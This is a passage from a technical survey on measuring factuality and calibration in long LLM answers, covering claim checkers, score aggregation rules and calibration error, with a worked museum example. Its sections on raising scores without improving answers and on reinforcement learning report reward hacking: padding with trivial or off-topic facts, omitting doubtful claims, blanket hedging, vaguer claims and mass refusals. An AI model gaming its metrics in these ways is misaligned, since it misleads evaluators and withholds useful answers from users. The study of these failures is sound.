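Opinions can affect how models rank. In 2024, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B scored slightly worse on FactBench than the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B. On the Hard prompts, FactBench's checker, VERIFY, rated 68.6% of the larger model's claims as supported, compared with 70.1% of the smaller one's. The larger model had a lower share of claims that the evidence contradicted, but it scored lower because more of its claims were undecidable.

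The researchers reviewed the 30 cases with the largest gaps between the two models and found that the 405B model used words such as "solid", "exclusive" and "well-known" more often. In one case, both models recommended the same book about the Debian operating system. The 70B model called it a guidebook to the basics, which the checker marked as supported. The 405B model called it a solid foundation for understanding the basics. The checker found one source that called the book "nice" but said it lacked depth, and marked the claim undecidable.

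A separate classifier labelled 9.4% of the 405B model's claims as subjective, compared with 7.5% of the 70B model's. If all the extra subjective claims were undecidable, they would lower the 405B model's score by about 1.9 points, enough to account for the gap on the Hard prompts. But the gap on the Easy prompts was 2.7 points, so subjective claims may not explain all of it. The 30 reviewed cases can't show whether they do, because the researchers chose them for their large gaps.

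The result also depends on the checker. Factcheck-GPT, which can draw on a language model's own knowledge, put the 405B model ahead on the Hard and Moderate prompts. FactBench's own two formulas also give different rankings on the Moderate prompts. The 70B model had a higher share of supported claims (75.8% against 75.1%), but the hallucination score, which halves the penalty for undecidable claims, slightly favored the 405B model (0.70 against 0.71, where lower is better).

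These are old models, and the finding is mainly about the metric. Changing an adjective was enough to turn a supported claim into an undecidable one, so the finding doesn't show that the larger model knew less or made more mistakes. An evaluator could test for this effect by removing evaluative words from both models' claims and checking them again.

### Why repeated sampling misleads

Scores based on the model's own uncertainty have a different problem with opinions. The museum model has an intrinsic confidence of 0.50 in both the workbench claim (c7) and the remark about charm (c8). This suggests that the model may be guessing about the workbench, but it means only that the model's praise varies in the remark about charm.

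Averaging uncertainty over c1 to c7 gives 2.43/7 = 0.347. Including c8 raises the average to 2.93/8 = 0.366, although c8 adds no false claim. If the model had instead called the museum charming in every sample, c8 would have no measured uncertainty. Including it would then lower the average to 0.304, and a stock phrase of praise would make the answer look more reliable.

The same thing happens with factual questions that have several right answers, such as "Name a desert animal." Goloburda and colleagues compared these with single-answer questions, both alone and mixed with questions too vague to answer.

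The table shows results for three of their methods, averaged over five models, on a scale where 1 is the best possible score and 0 is no better than discarding answers at random.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
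| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Stated confidence was the best of the three measures when there was one right answer and by far the worst when there were several. The model states its confidence without resampling, so disagreement between samples can't be the direct cause of the drop.

Uncertainty scores tend to be too high for good answers to questions with several right answers, and too low for bad answers to vague questions. For example, someone who asks how large the Ostermere museum is could mean its floor area or its collection. If the model always assumes they mean the collection and gives the same number, resampling shows no disagreement, even if they wanted the floor area. An evaluator therefore can't correct for ambiguity by subtracting a fixed amount from every uncertainty score.

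These questions all concern facts, so the study is only indirect evidence about matters of taste. Opinions should be at least as difficult, because the evaluator has no list of acceptable answers to compare the samples with.

Researchers often divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which here comes from ambiguity in the question. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, notes that methods that measure total uncertainty perform much worse on ambiguous questions. Separating the two types usually means generating several clarifications of the question or running several models, which the paper describes as too slow for answering medical questions in real time.

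*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) estimates a question's ambiguity from its plausible interpretations, before the model answers, rather than from differences among the answers. The paper argues that when answers differ because the model interprets the question in different ways, they only repeat information already in the interpretations. Answers can also differ for other reasons, such as gaps in knowledge, and then they can hide the ambiguity or exaggerate it. For the question about the museum's size, the paper's method would reveal the two meanings even if every answer gave the number of clocks.

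*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that information about ambiguity can also make uncertainty scores better at predicting errors. The method needs training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear, and the study covered only English. A label for opinions could similarly help the evaluator ignore disagreement about c8 while still counting it for c7.

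### Doubt and opinion can sound alike

A hedge such as "possibly" marks doubt about a fact, while "I think" can mark either doubt or opinion. It marks doubt in "I think it opened in 1924", where the date may be wrong, and opinion in "I think it's charming", which is a matter of taste. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gives "I think I have a copy in my desk" as an example of imperfect knowledge, and anyone could check that claim by opening the desk.

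An extractor therefore can't sort statements by their hedges alone. If it treated "I think" as a sign of opinion, it would drop the 1924 claim, and a model could get a false claim past the checker by writing "I think the collection holds 4,300 clocks." If it treated "I think" as a sign of doubt, it would record uncertainty about the museum's charm, which is not a matter of fact. A better test is whether evidence could make the hedge unnecessary. Someone who looked up the opening date could drop the "I think", but no research could settle whether the museum is charming.

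*An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) separates these questions by giving each claim several labels. One label records whether the claim is worth checking, another records its type, such as a prediction or a personal experience, and a third records whose claim it is, how certain that source is, and whether the source affirms or denies it. An evaluator could use similar labels to record "probably" in c3 as doubt without treating the founder's identity as a matter of opinion. Recording the source also helps with quoted opinions, because an evaluator can check whether a particular critic called the museum charming even though there is no settled answer to whether it is.

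A language model may interpret even a plain expression of doubt differently from a person. Belem and colleagues asked 94 people what probability a speaker had in mind when using phrases such as "likely", then put similar questions to ten language models. Seven models gave answers similar to people's. But the models' answers depended much more than people's on whether the statement was true, although the question was only about the speaker's belief. A judge model that treats the customs house story as true might therefore interpret "probably a customs house" as more certain than a human reader would.

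Opinions also distort scores that compare wording with confidence. The museum answer's faithfulness is 0.80 for c1 to c7. Including the opinion, c8, lowers it to 0.76, because the answer states c8 flatly and only half of the samples agree. If the answer said instead that the museum "may or may not be" the most charming on the coast, with a decisiveness of 0.5, faithfulness would rise to 0.82. The model would score higher for expressing doubt about something that has no right answer.

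## How claim scores become one response score

Hedging the remark about charm raised the museum answer's faithfulness score because that score is an average, which any item that scores well can raise, even if it is irrelevant. An evaluator can also count the errors, fail any response that contains one, set a target number of facts, or give some claims more weight. Each rule measures something different about the response and implies how likely a claim must be to be true before it is worth including.

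### Rules for combining verdicts

The table applies six rules to the claims with settled verdicts, c1 to c6. *S* is the number of true claims and *T* is the total number of claims. For each claim, *z* is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and *w* is its weight. The last column gives the probability of being true that an additional claim must exceed to raise the expected score.

| Rule | Question it answers | Formula | Museum answer | Add a claim if its chance is above |
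|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (precision) | What share of the claims is true? | *S*/*T* | 0.50 | The current score, 0.50 |
| Error count | How many false claims will a reader meet? | *T* − *S* | 3 | Never worthwhile |
| Any error fails | Can a reader use the answer without checking it? | 1 if *S* = *T*, otherwise 0 | 0 | Never worthwhile |
| F1@*K*, with *K* = 6 | Is the answer both accurate and full? | 2*S*/(*T* + *K*), while *S* ≤ *K* | 0.50 | Half the current score, 0.25 |
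| Cost per claim, *ε* = 0.6 | Do the true claims outweigh the cost of all the claims? | *S* − *εT* | −0.6 | *ε*, 0.60 |
| Weighted mean | What share of the important content is true? | Σ*wz*/Σ*w* | Depends on the weights | The current score |

If a response's score is the mean of its claim scores, a model that is right 90% of the time lowers its expected score by adding a claim with an 80% chance of being true, while a model that is right 30% of the time raises its expected score by adding one with a 50% chance. If the score instead counts errors, or fails any response that contains one, adding a claim can never improve it, so an empty response gets the best score. Failing any response with an error is also very strict on long answers. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, an untrained Llama 3.1 8B made about 27 claims per biography. If each claim had a 95% chance of being true,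 independently of the others, only a quarter of such biographies would pass.

Wei and colleagues introduced F1@*K* in the SAFE paper, where *K* is the number of facts a user wants. The formula in the table is a simpler form of the one given for VeriScore. It shows that the rule is lenient towards guesses, because at a score of 0.50, adding a claim with a 30% chance of being true raises the expected score. Once the response has *K* true claims, recall can't rise, and extra errors only lower precision.

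The score depends heavily on *K*. The same biographies from the untrained model scored 0.442 with *K* at 5 and 0.331 with *K* at 29. The six models in that comparison kept their order on biographies at every *K*. Only one model improved while still writing full answers, but its improvement was no longer statistically significant when *K* rose from 20 to 23.

The deduction per claim comes from Liu and Wang's training reward, which gives 0.4 points for a true claim and −0.6 for a false one. This is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' penalty with *L* = 1.5. Without the deduction, a false claim would lose no points, and the model could raise its reward by adding as many claims as possible. With a deduction of 1, a true claim earns nothing, and models trained that way became too cautious and left out more of the facts they should have included.

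Weights help when some claims matter more than others. If a visitor cares three times as much about the museum's location (c1) as about anything else, the museum answer's score rises from 0.50 to 5/8, or 0.63. Someone has to choose the weights, and the simplest choice is to give irrelevant claims a weight of zero. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, removing these claims lowered precision for models that wrote long answers, by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on a wider set of questions. Those figures are upper limits, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals.

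### Combining confidences

Scores that use the model's own uncertainty combine confidences instead of verdicts. Bouchard and colleagues treat the way they are combined as a separate design choice and compare several options. The table shows each option applied to c1 to c6, except a rank-weighted average, which weights each confidence by its rank.

| Rule | Museum answer | Effect in the experiments |
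|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.68 | Best overall |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | Competitive with the mean |
| Minimum | 0.30 | Lowered the correlation with accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average |
| Drop claims at or below 0.5, then take the mean | 0.84 | Raised the accuracy of the edited text |

The geometric mean and the rank-weighted average beat the mean in about a fifth of the combinations of model and scoring method. The minimum did worst, and Bouchard and colleagues conclude that one low-confidence claim is weak evidence of the accuracy of the whole response. However, they measured accuracy as the share of claims that were correct, which is a mean. The test therefore favours averaging and doesn't show how well the minimum predicts whether a response contains any error. They still suggest the minimum for high-risk uses, where a single unsupported claim matters more than the average.

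The last rule gives a confidence for the edited response, not the original. For the museum answer, 0.84 is the confidence for a version that leaves out the claims about the repairs and the number of clocks.

In *AGSC*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) weight claims by theme. They argue that a long answer often covers several themes, and that a plain average gives minor or off-topic parts too much influence. Their method groups sentences or claims into themes, and a sentence can belong partly to several. It averages the uncertainty within each theme, then weights each average by the theme's share of the response.

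With GPT-4.1 mini on LongFact, the correlation between uncertainty and factual accuracy was −0.370 with the themes and −0.204 without them, where −1 would be perfect. On biographies, which vary less in subject, it was −0.708 with the themes and −0.679 without.

The published formulas can't explain this gain, because they reduce to the plain mean. Suppose c1, c2, c4 and c5 form a theme about the building and its history, while c3 and c6 form one about the founder and collection. The themes' average uncertainties are 0.2075 and 0.55, and weighting them by four-sixths and two-sixths gives 0.32, the same as the average over all six claims. This holds for any number of themes, and also when a claim belongs partly to several themes, because averaging divides by a theme's size and weighting multiplies by it again. Giving both themes equal weight would instead produce 0.38. The measured gain must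 therefore come from some difference between the tested versions that the formulas don't describe.

On biographies, deciding which sentences to count mattered more than the theme weights did. When the other sampled answers neither support nor contradict a sentence, the program either splits it into claims or omits it as irrelevant. Removing this step weakened the correlation from −0.708 to −0.512. Keeping the omitted sentences with an uncertainty of 0.5 weakened it to −0.540.

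### Raising a score without improving the answer

The next table shows how four changes to the museum answer affect each score. The trivial facts are statements such as "Clocks show the time", which the model states without hedging and repeats in every sample. As before, *H* also includes the workbench (c7). We assume the checker ignores hedges and judges the underlying claim.

| Change | Precision | True claims | False claims | Confident-error rate | Faithfulness | F1@6 | *H* (lower is better) |
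|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.845 | 0.50 | 1.32 |
| Hedge every claim to *d* = 0.5 | 0.50 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.722 | 0.50 | 1.32 |
| Drop claims with *p* below 0.7 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.923 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Keep only c1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Add six trivial true facts | 0.75 | 9 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.923 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

Hedging every claim removes all the confident errors, but readers still get the same three false claims and can no longer tell which claims the model is surer of.

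Dropping the doubtful claims can be a legitimate way to raise precision. Here it removes two errors and one true claim, the founder's name, and some readers would prefer the result. But precision doesn't measure the loss of true claims, so it keeps rising until only the claim about the harbour front is left.

Adding the trivial facts improves every score in the table, even though all three errors remain. F1@6 gains the most because they take the answer past the metric's target of six true claims.

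The effect of padding with opinions depends on the pipeline. Suppose the model adds six remarks like c8. If the extractor drops them, no evidence-based score changes. If the checker marks them undecidable and they earn no credit, precision falls to 3/12 and *H* rises to 6.5/√13 = 1.80, so the padding makes both scores worse. If the checker confirms a factual part of each, for example that this is a small museum on the coast, the opinions have the same effect as the trivial facts and precision rises to 9/12.

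Six stock phrases of praise, repeated in every sample, would still halve the average uncertainty, from 0.32 to 0.16, and raise faithfulness to 0.923.

### What models do when developers train on these scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favour those with the highest reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding only factual accuracy made a model write much shorter and less detailed answers, since an answer whose only claim is correct has perfect precision. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports overly brief or uninformative answers as a common failure.

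Chen and colleagues therefore use a reward with three parts:

*S*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *S*) + *μ* × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

The first part of the reward alone would still favour cutting the museum answer to c1, which scores 1/2, while all six claims together score 3/7. With natural logarithms, a *λ* above about 0.1 reverses this preference. But rewarding detail also encourages padding. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes called him an immigration attorney, said it lacked details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The third part of the reward is meant to prevent such padding.

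When the reward included all three parts, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks, while the number of supported claims rose by 23%. A judge preferred the new answers to the original model's slightly more than half the time. Training for factual accuracy therefore doesn't have to shorten answers if the reward also covers detail and quality.

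*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retrained this method with about a tenth of the original steps and found that padding still earned reward. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a version trained without the relevance part had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The answer got 0.93 from the first part of the reward and nothing for relevance. This doesn't show that training caused the padding, because removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by about 7 points for the untrained model and only 4 for the model trained on the full reward.

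Two other methods in the same study show how omission can raise a score. FAITH trains a model partly on short reference answers, and the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. The reference answers caused this shortening before the reward had any effect. The FAITH model had the highest precision of any model, at 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained one, but its F1@20 was only 0.037 against 0.370. KnowRL's published model declined to answer 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10.2% before training. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

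*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives a response a reward of 1 if the checker finds no contradiction with retrieved web pages and 0 if it finds any. This all-or-nothing rule did not shorten answers the most. It cut the hallucination rate on long answers by 39.3%, and the model kept nearly as many correct claims. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a model trained on VeriScore.

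The reward alone can't explain this result, because a blank answer would also earn 1. Training included a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the researchers stopped it early if other skills declined by more than 10%. The two rewards differ both in how they combine claims and in how they treat claims that the evidence can't settle. The all-or-nothing reward ignores these claims, while VeriScore counts them against the model, which further encourages the model to omit them.

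A target number of facts can also keep answers from shrinking. A published model trained with FactAlign, a method that trains on F1@100, made 45 claims per response, compared with 46 for the model it started from. It made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones.

Rewards that don't penalise errors have the opposite effect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on checklists of what a good answer should contain. The answers became much longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. Longer answers tended to meet more of the items that required something to be present, but not more of those that required something to be absent. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a penalty for excessive length to its factuality reward, so developers may have to guard against both problems.

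There is less evidence about vagueness. In an example that Liu and Wang use to build training data, the model considers how many demonstrators the police killed in Chicago the day before the Haymarket Riot of 1886. It gives "two" a confidence of 0.4, then switches to what it calls the "vaguer claim" that police killed several, which it gives 0.95. This may be the honest choice when sources disagree, but it also teaches the model that a less precise claim is safer. Their training penalises claims too vague to check, but "several" would probably avoid the penalty. The example shows that the model can learn to choose vaguer claims, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

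Hedging is also hard to assess because these studies mostly count refusals rather than hedged claims. LoGU increased hedging, but it directly trained models to hedge. It is still unknown whether a model would learn to hedge everything if developers rewarded it only for avoiding confident errors.

### Which numbers to report together

A second number can expose most of these changes:

| Change | What it improves | What exposes it |
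|---|---|---|
| Hedge everything | Confident-error rate | Faithfulness falls, and the error rate doesn't improve |
| Leave out doubtful claims | Precision, faithfulness, *H* | The number of true claims falls |
| Add trivial facts | Precision, F1@*K*, faithfulness, *H* | The number of false claims doesn't fall |
| Add stock praise | Faithfulness, average uncertainty | The gain disappears without the opinions |
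| Make claims vaguer | Precision | None of these numbers |

Reporting the error rate alongside faithfulness discourages blanket hedging. It also shows when a model has only learned to repeat its false claims more consistently. But leaving out doubtful claims improves both measures. In the museum answer, it lowers the error rate from 0.50 to 0.33 and raises faithfulness from 0.845 to 0.923. Reporting precision with the number of true claims reveals that omission, but adding trivial facts raises both.

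An evaluator who wants to block omission, padding and blanket hedging should report the number of relevant true claims, the number of false claims and faithfulness. Omitting the founder's name lowers the number of relevant true claims, and padding improves neither count. Blanket hedging lowers faithfulness here because the model is confident in half of its claims. If its confidence in every claim were near 0.5, hedging them all would raise faithfulness, as it should.

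Vague claims need a different check, because "several demonstrators" counts as one true claim, the same as an exact number. FactRBench, which Liu and Wang use to measure recall, has a list of reference facts for each question. If the list includes the exact number, a grader can give no credit for "several". For an obscure subject like the Ostermere museum, someone would first have to write that list.

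## Whether the scores are calibrated

Readers who see a confidence score next to each claim will take it literally, so the score needs to be calibrated as well as good at ranking claims. Testing calibration depends on verdicts about the claims, which can be wrong.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts claims into ranges by confidence and compares the average confidence in each range with the share of its claims that are true. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each range:

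calibration error = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |*a* − *m*|

For each range, *n* is the number of claims, *a* is the share that are true and *m* is their average confidence. *N* is the total number of claims.

For c1 to c6 in the museum answer, the average intrinsic confidence is 0.68 and half of the claims are true. With a single range, the calibration error is therefore 0.18. With ten equal ranges, it is 0.345:

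| Range | Claims | Average confidence | Share true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | c1, c4 | 0.935 | 0.5 | 0.145 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | c2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | c3 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.067 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | c5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.067 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | c6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.050 |

Most of these ranges hold only one claim, which is either true or false, so even a sensible confidence of 0.60 leaves a gap of 0.40. Six claims are far too few for this measure, so researchers usually pool the claims from hundreds of responses.

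Liu and Wang give more weight to AUROC because a model can get a low calibration error by using its average accuracy as its confidence in every claim.

### Errors that cancel within a response

An evaluator can also test calibration on whole responses, by comparing a response's average confidence with the share of its claims that are true. However, overconfidence in some claims can cancel underconfidence in others. Suppose a response makes four claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the last two are true. The average confidence is 0.5 and half of the claims are true, so the response looks perfectly calibrated, even though the confidence in each claim is off by 0.9.

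Claims can also be perfectly calibrated when responses are not. Suppose a model writes equally often about famous and obscure museums, with two claims per answer. Its confidences are 0.9 and 0.5 for famous museums, and 0.5 and 0.1 for obscure ones. The claims at 0.9 are true 90% of the time, and those at 0.1 are true 10% of the time. The claims at 0.5 are always true for famous museums and never for obscure ones, so half of them are true overall. Confidence therefore matches accuracy at every level. But answers about famous museums have an average confidence of 0.7 and 95% of their claims are true, while answers about obscure museums have an average confidence of 0.3 and 5% of their claims are true, so the response-level error is 0.25.

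*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) distinguished the calibration of individual claims from that of whole responses and measured both. The researchers collected answers from seven open models on three datasets: biographies, LongFact and WildHallu, which covers people and things mentioned in real chats. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search. The table shows the calibration error of three confidence scores for Mistral 7B, first for claims and then for responses.

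| Confidence score | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 20 sampled answers that support the claim | 0.137, 0.085 | 0.084, 0.025 | 0.127, 0.103 |
| The same, ignoring answers that don't mention it | 0.422, 0.387 | 0.134, 0.119 | 0.266, 0.262 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges the claim, given the topic | 0.248, 0.083 | 0.157, 0.041 | 0.206, 0.061 |

For the three smallest models, the study published 45 such pairs. The claim-level error was higher in 41 of them, and in the other four the two errors differed by less than 0.01. The size of the gap depends on the score. The third score looks about three times better at the response level, probably because it is too high for some claims and too low for others, and averaging cancels these errors. The second score barely improves, as one would expect of a score that is too high for nearly every claim.

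Even the best single score had a claim-level error of at least 0.10 on biographies, whereas a well-calibrated model would have an error of about 0.01, according to the study. The sampling score's error didn't fall with model size, staying between 0.100 and 0.137 on biographies for all seven models. Larger models did get better at rating their own claims from 0 to 10, with the error falling from 0.268 for Llama 3 8B to 0.106 for the 70B version.

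Combining sampling with the model's own ratings reduced the error further. One method takes a weighted average of the two scores and adjusts the weight by how far they disagree. The algebra reduces to

combined confidence = weighted average − *γ*(*B* − *A*)²,

where *A* and *B* are the two scores and *γ* is a small constant. With equal weights and *γ* = 0.1, scores of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.496, while scores of 0 and 1 give 0.40. The correction can only lower confidence, so it helps where a model is overconfident. On Llama 3 8B's biographies the error fell to 0.041, compared with 0.109 for a plain weighted average. The gains for Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B were much smaller.

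### Sampling and stated confidence in 2026

The comparison by Bouchard and colleagues covers newer models, but the calibration errors are no lower. The table gives the range across their five models. "Entailment" is agreement with the sampled answers, and "verbalised" is the model's stated confidence.

| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, entailment | 0.10–0.15 | 0.14–0.17 |
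| Claims, verbalised | 0.09–0.23 | 0.06–0.28 |
| Sentences, entailment | 0.13–0.17 | 0.15–0.22 |
| Sentences, verbalised | 0.28–0.48 | 0.26–0.49 |

The first and last rows differ in both the method and the unit. On biographies, changing only the method raises the average error from 0.12 to 0.16, and changing only the unit raises it to 0.15. Changing both raises it to 0.40, a far larger increase than the two separate increases combined.

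The accuracy figures suggest why. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 72% of claims right but only 46% of sentences, because one wrong detail makes a whole sentence wrong. The calibration error of its verbalised confidence was 0.21 for claims and 0.45 for sentences. If all of this error is overconfidence, its average rating was about 0.93 for claims and 0.91 for sentences, so its ratings were barely lower for sentences even though a sentence can be wrong in more ways. Sampling gives sentences lower scores automatically, because another answer is less likely to support five details than one.

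A better-calibrated score can still be worse at ranking claims. For GPT-4o's biographies, verbalised confidence had a lower calibration error than entailment (0.09 against 0.15) but also a lower AUROC (0.61 against 0.72). PageRank, one of the graph-based scores, ranked biography claims reasonably well (AUROC of 0.69 to 0.77) but was poorly calibrated (error of 0.63 to 0.78). It divides a total of 1 among all the claims and answers in the graph, so each claim gets a score close to zero, however reliable it is. Rescaling the scores using some labelled claims could fix this without changing the ranking.

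A score can also have a low error by accident. One score is computed by asking the model a question about each sentence and counting how often its replies match word for word. It had the lowest sentence-level error in eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but its error on claims from the biographies was 0.32 to 0.44. Exact matches are rare, so the score tends to be low, which suits sentences because about half of them are wrong.

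Calibration matters less to a developer who only needs a cut-off for dropping claims. Bouchard and colleagues tested whether a cut-off chosen on one dataset works on another, using the F1 score for Llama 4 Maverick's claims. With entailment on biographies, F1 was 0.840 with a cut-off chosen on biographies and 0.812 with one chosen on science and geography. About 69% of the claims were correct, so accepting every claim would have scored about 0.81. By this measure, the transferred cut-off lost all the benefit of scoring the claims, although Bouchard and colleagues conclude that cut-offs transfer with minimal loss.

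### Training a model to state its confidence

Liu and Wang's method, CURE, trains a model to reason about a question and then list its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The training has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from examples in which another language model has corrected the confidences to match VeriScore's verdicts: above 0.8 for supported claims, around 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.
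2. The model learns to prefer the better calibrated of two outputs. Both contain the same claims, and only the confidences and the reasoning about them differ.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards true claims. The updates apply only to the words of the claims, so they don't directly train the confidences.

When the user asks a question, the system drops claims below a chosen confidence threshold and writes the answer from the rest, showing each claim's confidence beside it.

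Liu and Wang separate the second and third stages because a single reward for both goals made the model overconfident. When they added the Brier score to the reward for true claims, about 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. As training makes more claims true, the model loses little reward by stating high confidence for all of them. If 84% of claims are true, attaching 0.95 to every claim instead of 0.84 lowers the reward by only 0.012 points per claim, while turning a false claim into a true one raises it by a full point.

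Their other explanation is that reinforcement learning compares whole outputs containing different claims. One output may win because it contains more true claims, even if its confidences are worse. The pairs in the second stage avoid this by keeping the claims the same.

These are the results on FactBench for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training after the first stage | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
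|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| One reward for both goals | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.620 |
| The same, with true and false claims rebalanced | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.621 |
| Calibration pairs only | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.648 |
| Calibration pairs, then accuracy | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 |

The main evidence for separate training is AUROC. The best joint reward came close to separate training on calibration error, and training on the calibration pairs alone didn't lower that error at all. The pairs taught the model to tell its true claims from its false ones, which is arguably more useful but isn't calibration in the strict sense.

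Accuracy rose from 74.5% for the original model to 90.2% for CURE on LongFact, and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. Some of this gain may come from how the claims were collected, since VeriScore extracted them from the original model's answers but took CURE's directly from the list CURE produced.

On biographies, calibration error rose from 0.124 for the original model, whose confidence came from its token probabilities, to 0.189 after training. It reached 0.438 after the first stage, and the later stages reversed most of that increase. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's low error to its low accuracy combined with uniformly low confidence. That could explain the change in calibration error but not the slight drop in AUROC, from 0.691 to 0.676.

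### When the checker is wrong

All these figures treat the checker's verdict as the truth. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and makes 100 claims at 90% confidence, of which 90 are true. If the checker gets 10% of its verdicts wrong in both directions, it accepts 81 of the true claims and one of the false ones. The measured accuracy is 82%, and the model looks overconfident by 8 points. In general, if *q* is the true share and *ε* the checker's error rate, the measured share is

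*q*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *q*)*ε* = *q* + *ε*(1 − 2*q*).

The table compares this case with a checker that wrongly rejects 10% of true claims but never accepts a false one.

| Confidence and true share | Measured share, errors in both directions | Measured share, true claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

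Checker errors in both directions make the model look overconfident above 0.5 and underconfident below it. One-sided errors make it look overconfident everywhere. They can also hide real underconfidence, since a model that assigns 82% confidence to claims that are true 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated according to the first checker's verdicts. Training on those verdicts would teach the model to understate its confidence.

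Real checkers make enough mistakes for this to matter. *Atomic Calibration* reviewed 30 samples and found an error rate of 6.4%, which it calls manageable. That figure includes badly split claims as well as wrong verdicts. If all the errors were wrong verdicts, spread evenly, a perfectly calibrated model could show a calibration error of up to 0.064, more than half the error measured for the paper's best score on biographies.

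The direction of a checker's errors matters as much as their number. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two of the researchers labelled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, which makes it much closer to the one-sided checker. VeriScore also supported 35% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies. If the audit's rates applied to those claims, the correct figure would be about 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 57%. A model with an average confidence of 0.57 would then look overconfident by 22 points solely because of the checker's errors. This is a rough estimate, since the two researchers agreed on only 78% of the claims.

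The choice of evidence can have a similar effect. When the researchers checked the biography claims against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that gave full answers, and the models' ranking changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Bouchard and colleagues also graded against Wikipedia and instructed the grader to reject anything the article didn't contain. Part of the overconfidence they measured may therefore reflect gaps in Wikipedia.

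Claim extraction adds further noise. In the reproduction study, two runs of VeriScore on the same responses extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A calibration error is hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the extractor, the checker and the evidence, and has people check a sample of both accepted and rejected claims.

### Tasks with exact answers

Another way to avoid checker errors is to use tasks that don't need a checker. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* introduces SALT, a benchmark whose main results come from six kinds of generated tasks in logic, mathematics, code, translation and finding several items in a long text. A program creates each task together with its only correct answer. For example, if an entry in the product of two matrices should be 135, both 13 and −135 are wrong. Because the program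 can generate new tasks indefinitely, models can't have memorised the answers.

The researchers scored each answer by line and by smallest meaningful unit, such as one entry in a matrix. They took confidence mainly from the probabilities of the tokens in each unit, and tested over 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Confidence often distinguished right lines from wrong ones but largely failed to do so for single entries. Confidence scores may therefore help flag a wrong line without showing which number in it is wrong. Step-by-step reasoning made answers more accurate but made confidence less reliable for ranking them.

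Bouchard and colleagues found the opposite, that claims were easier to rank than sentences. They used agreement between sampled answers on factual questions, whereas SALT mostly uses token probabilities on calculations and similar tasks. Both results can therefore be right.

SALT also separates ranking across answers from ranking within an answer, which a pooled AUROC mixes together. If a model is confident throughout an easy answer and doubtful throughout a hard one, pooling the units from both gives a high AUROC, even if its confidence doesn't distinguish errors from correct units within either answer. Someone reading only the museum answer needs the ranking within that answer.

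Multiplying matrices doesn't require a model to recall facts such as who founded a museum, and each answer has only one acceptable form. SALT can therefore show how confidence signals behave when every verdict is right, but not how well calibrated a model is about obscure facts.

### Claims with no outcome to compare with

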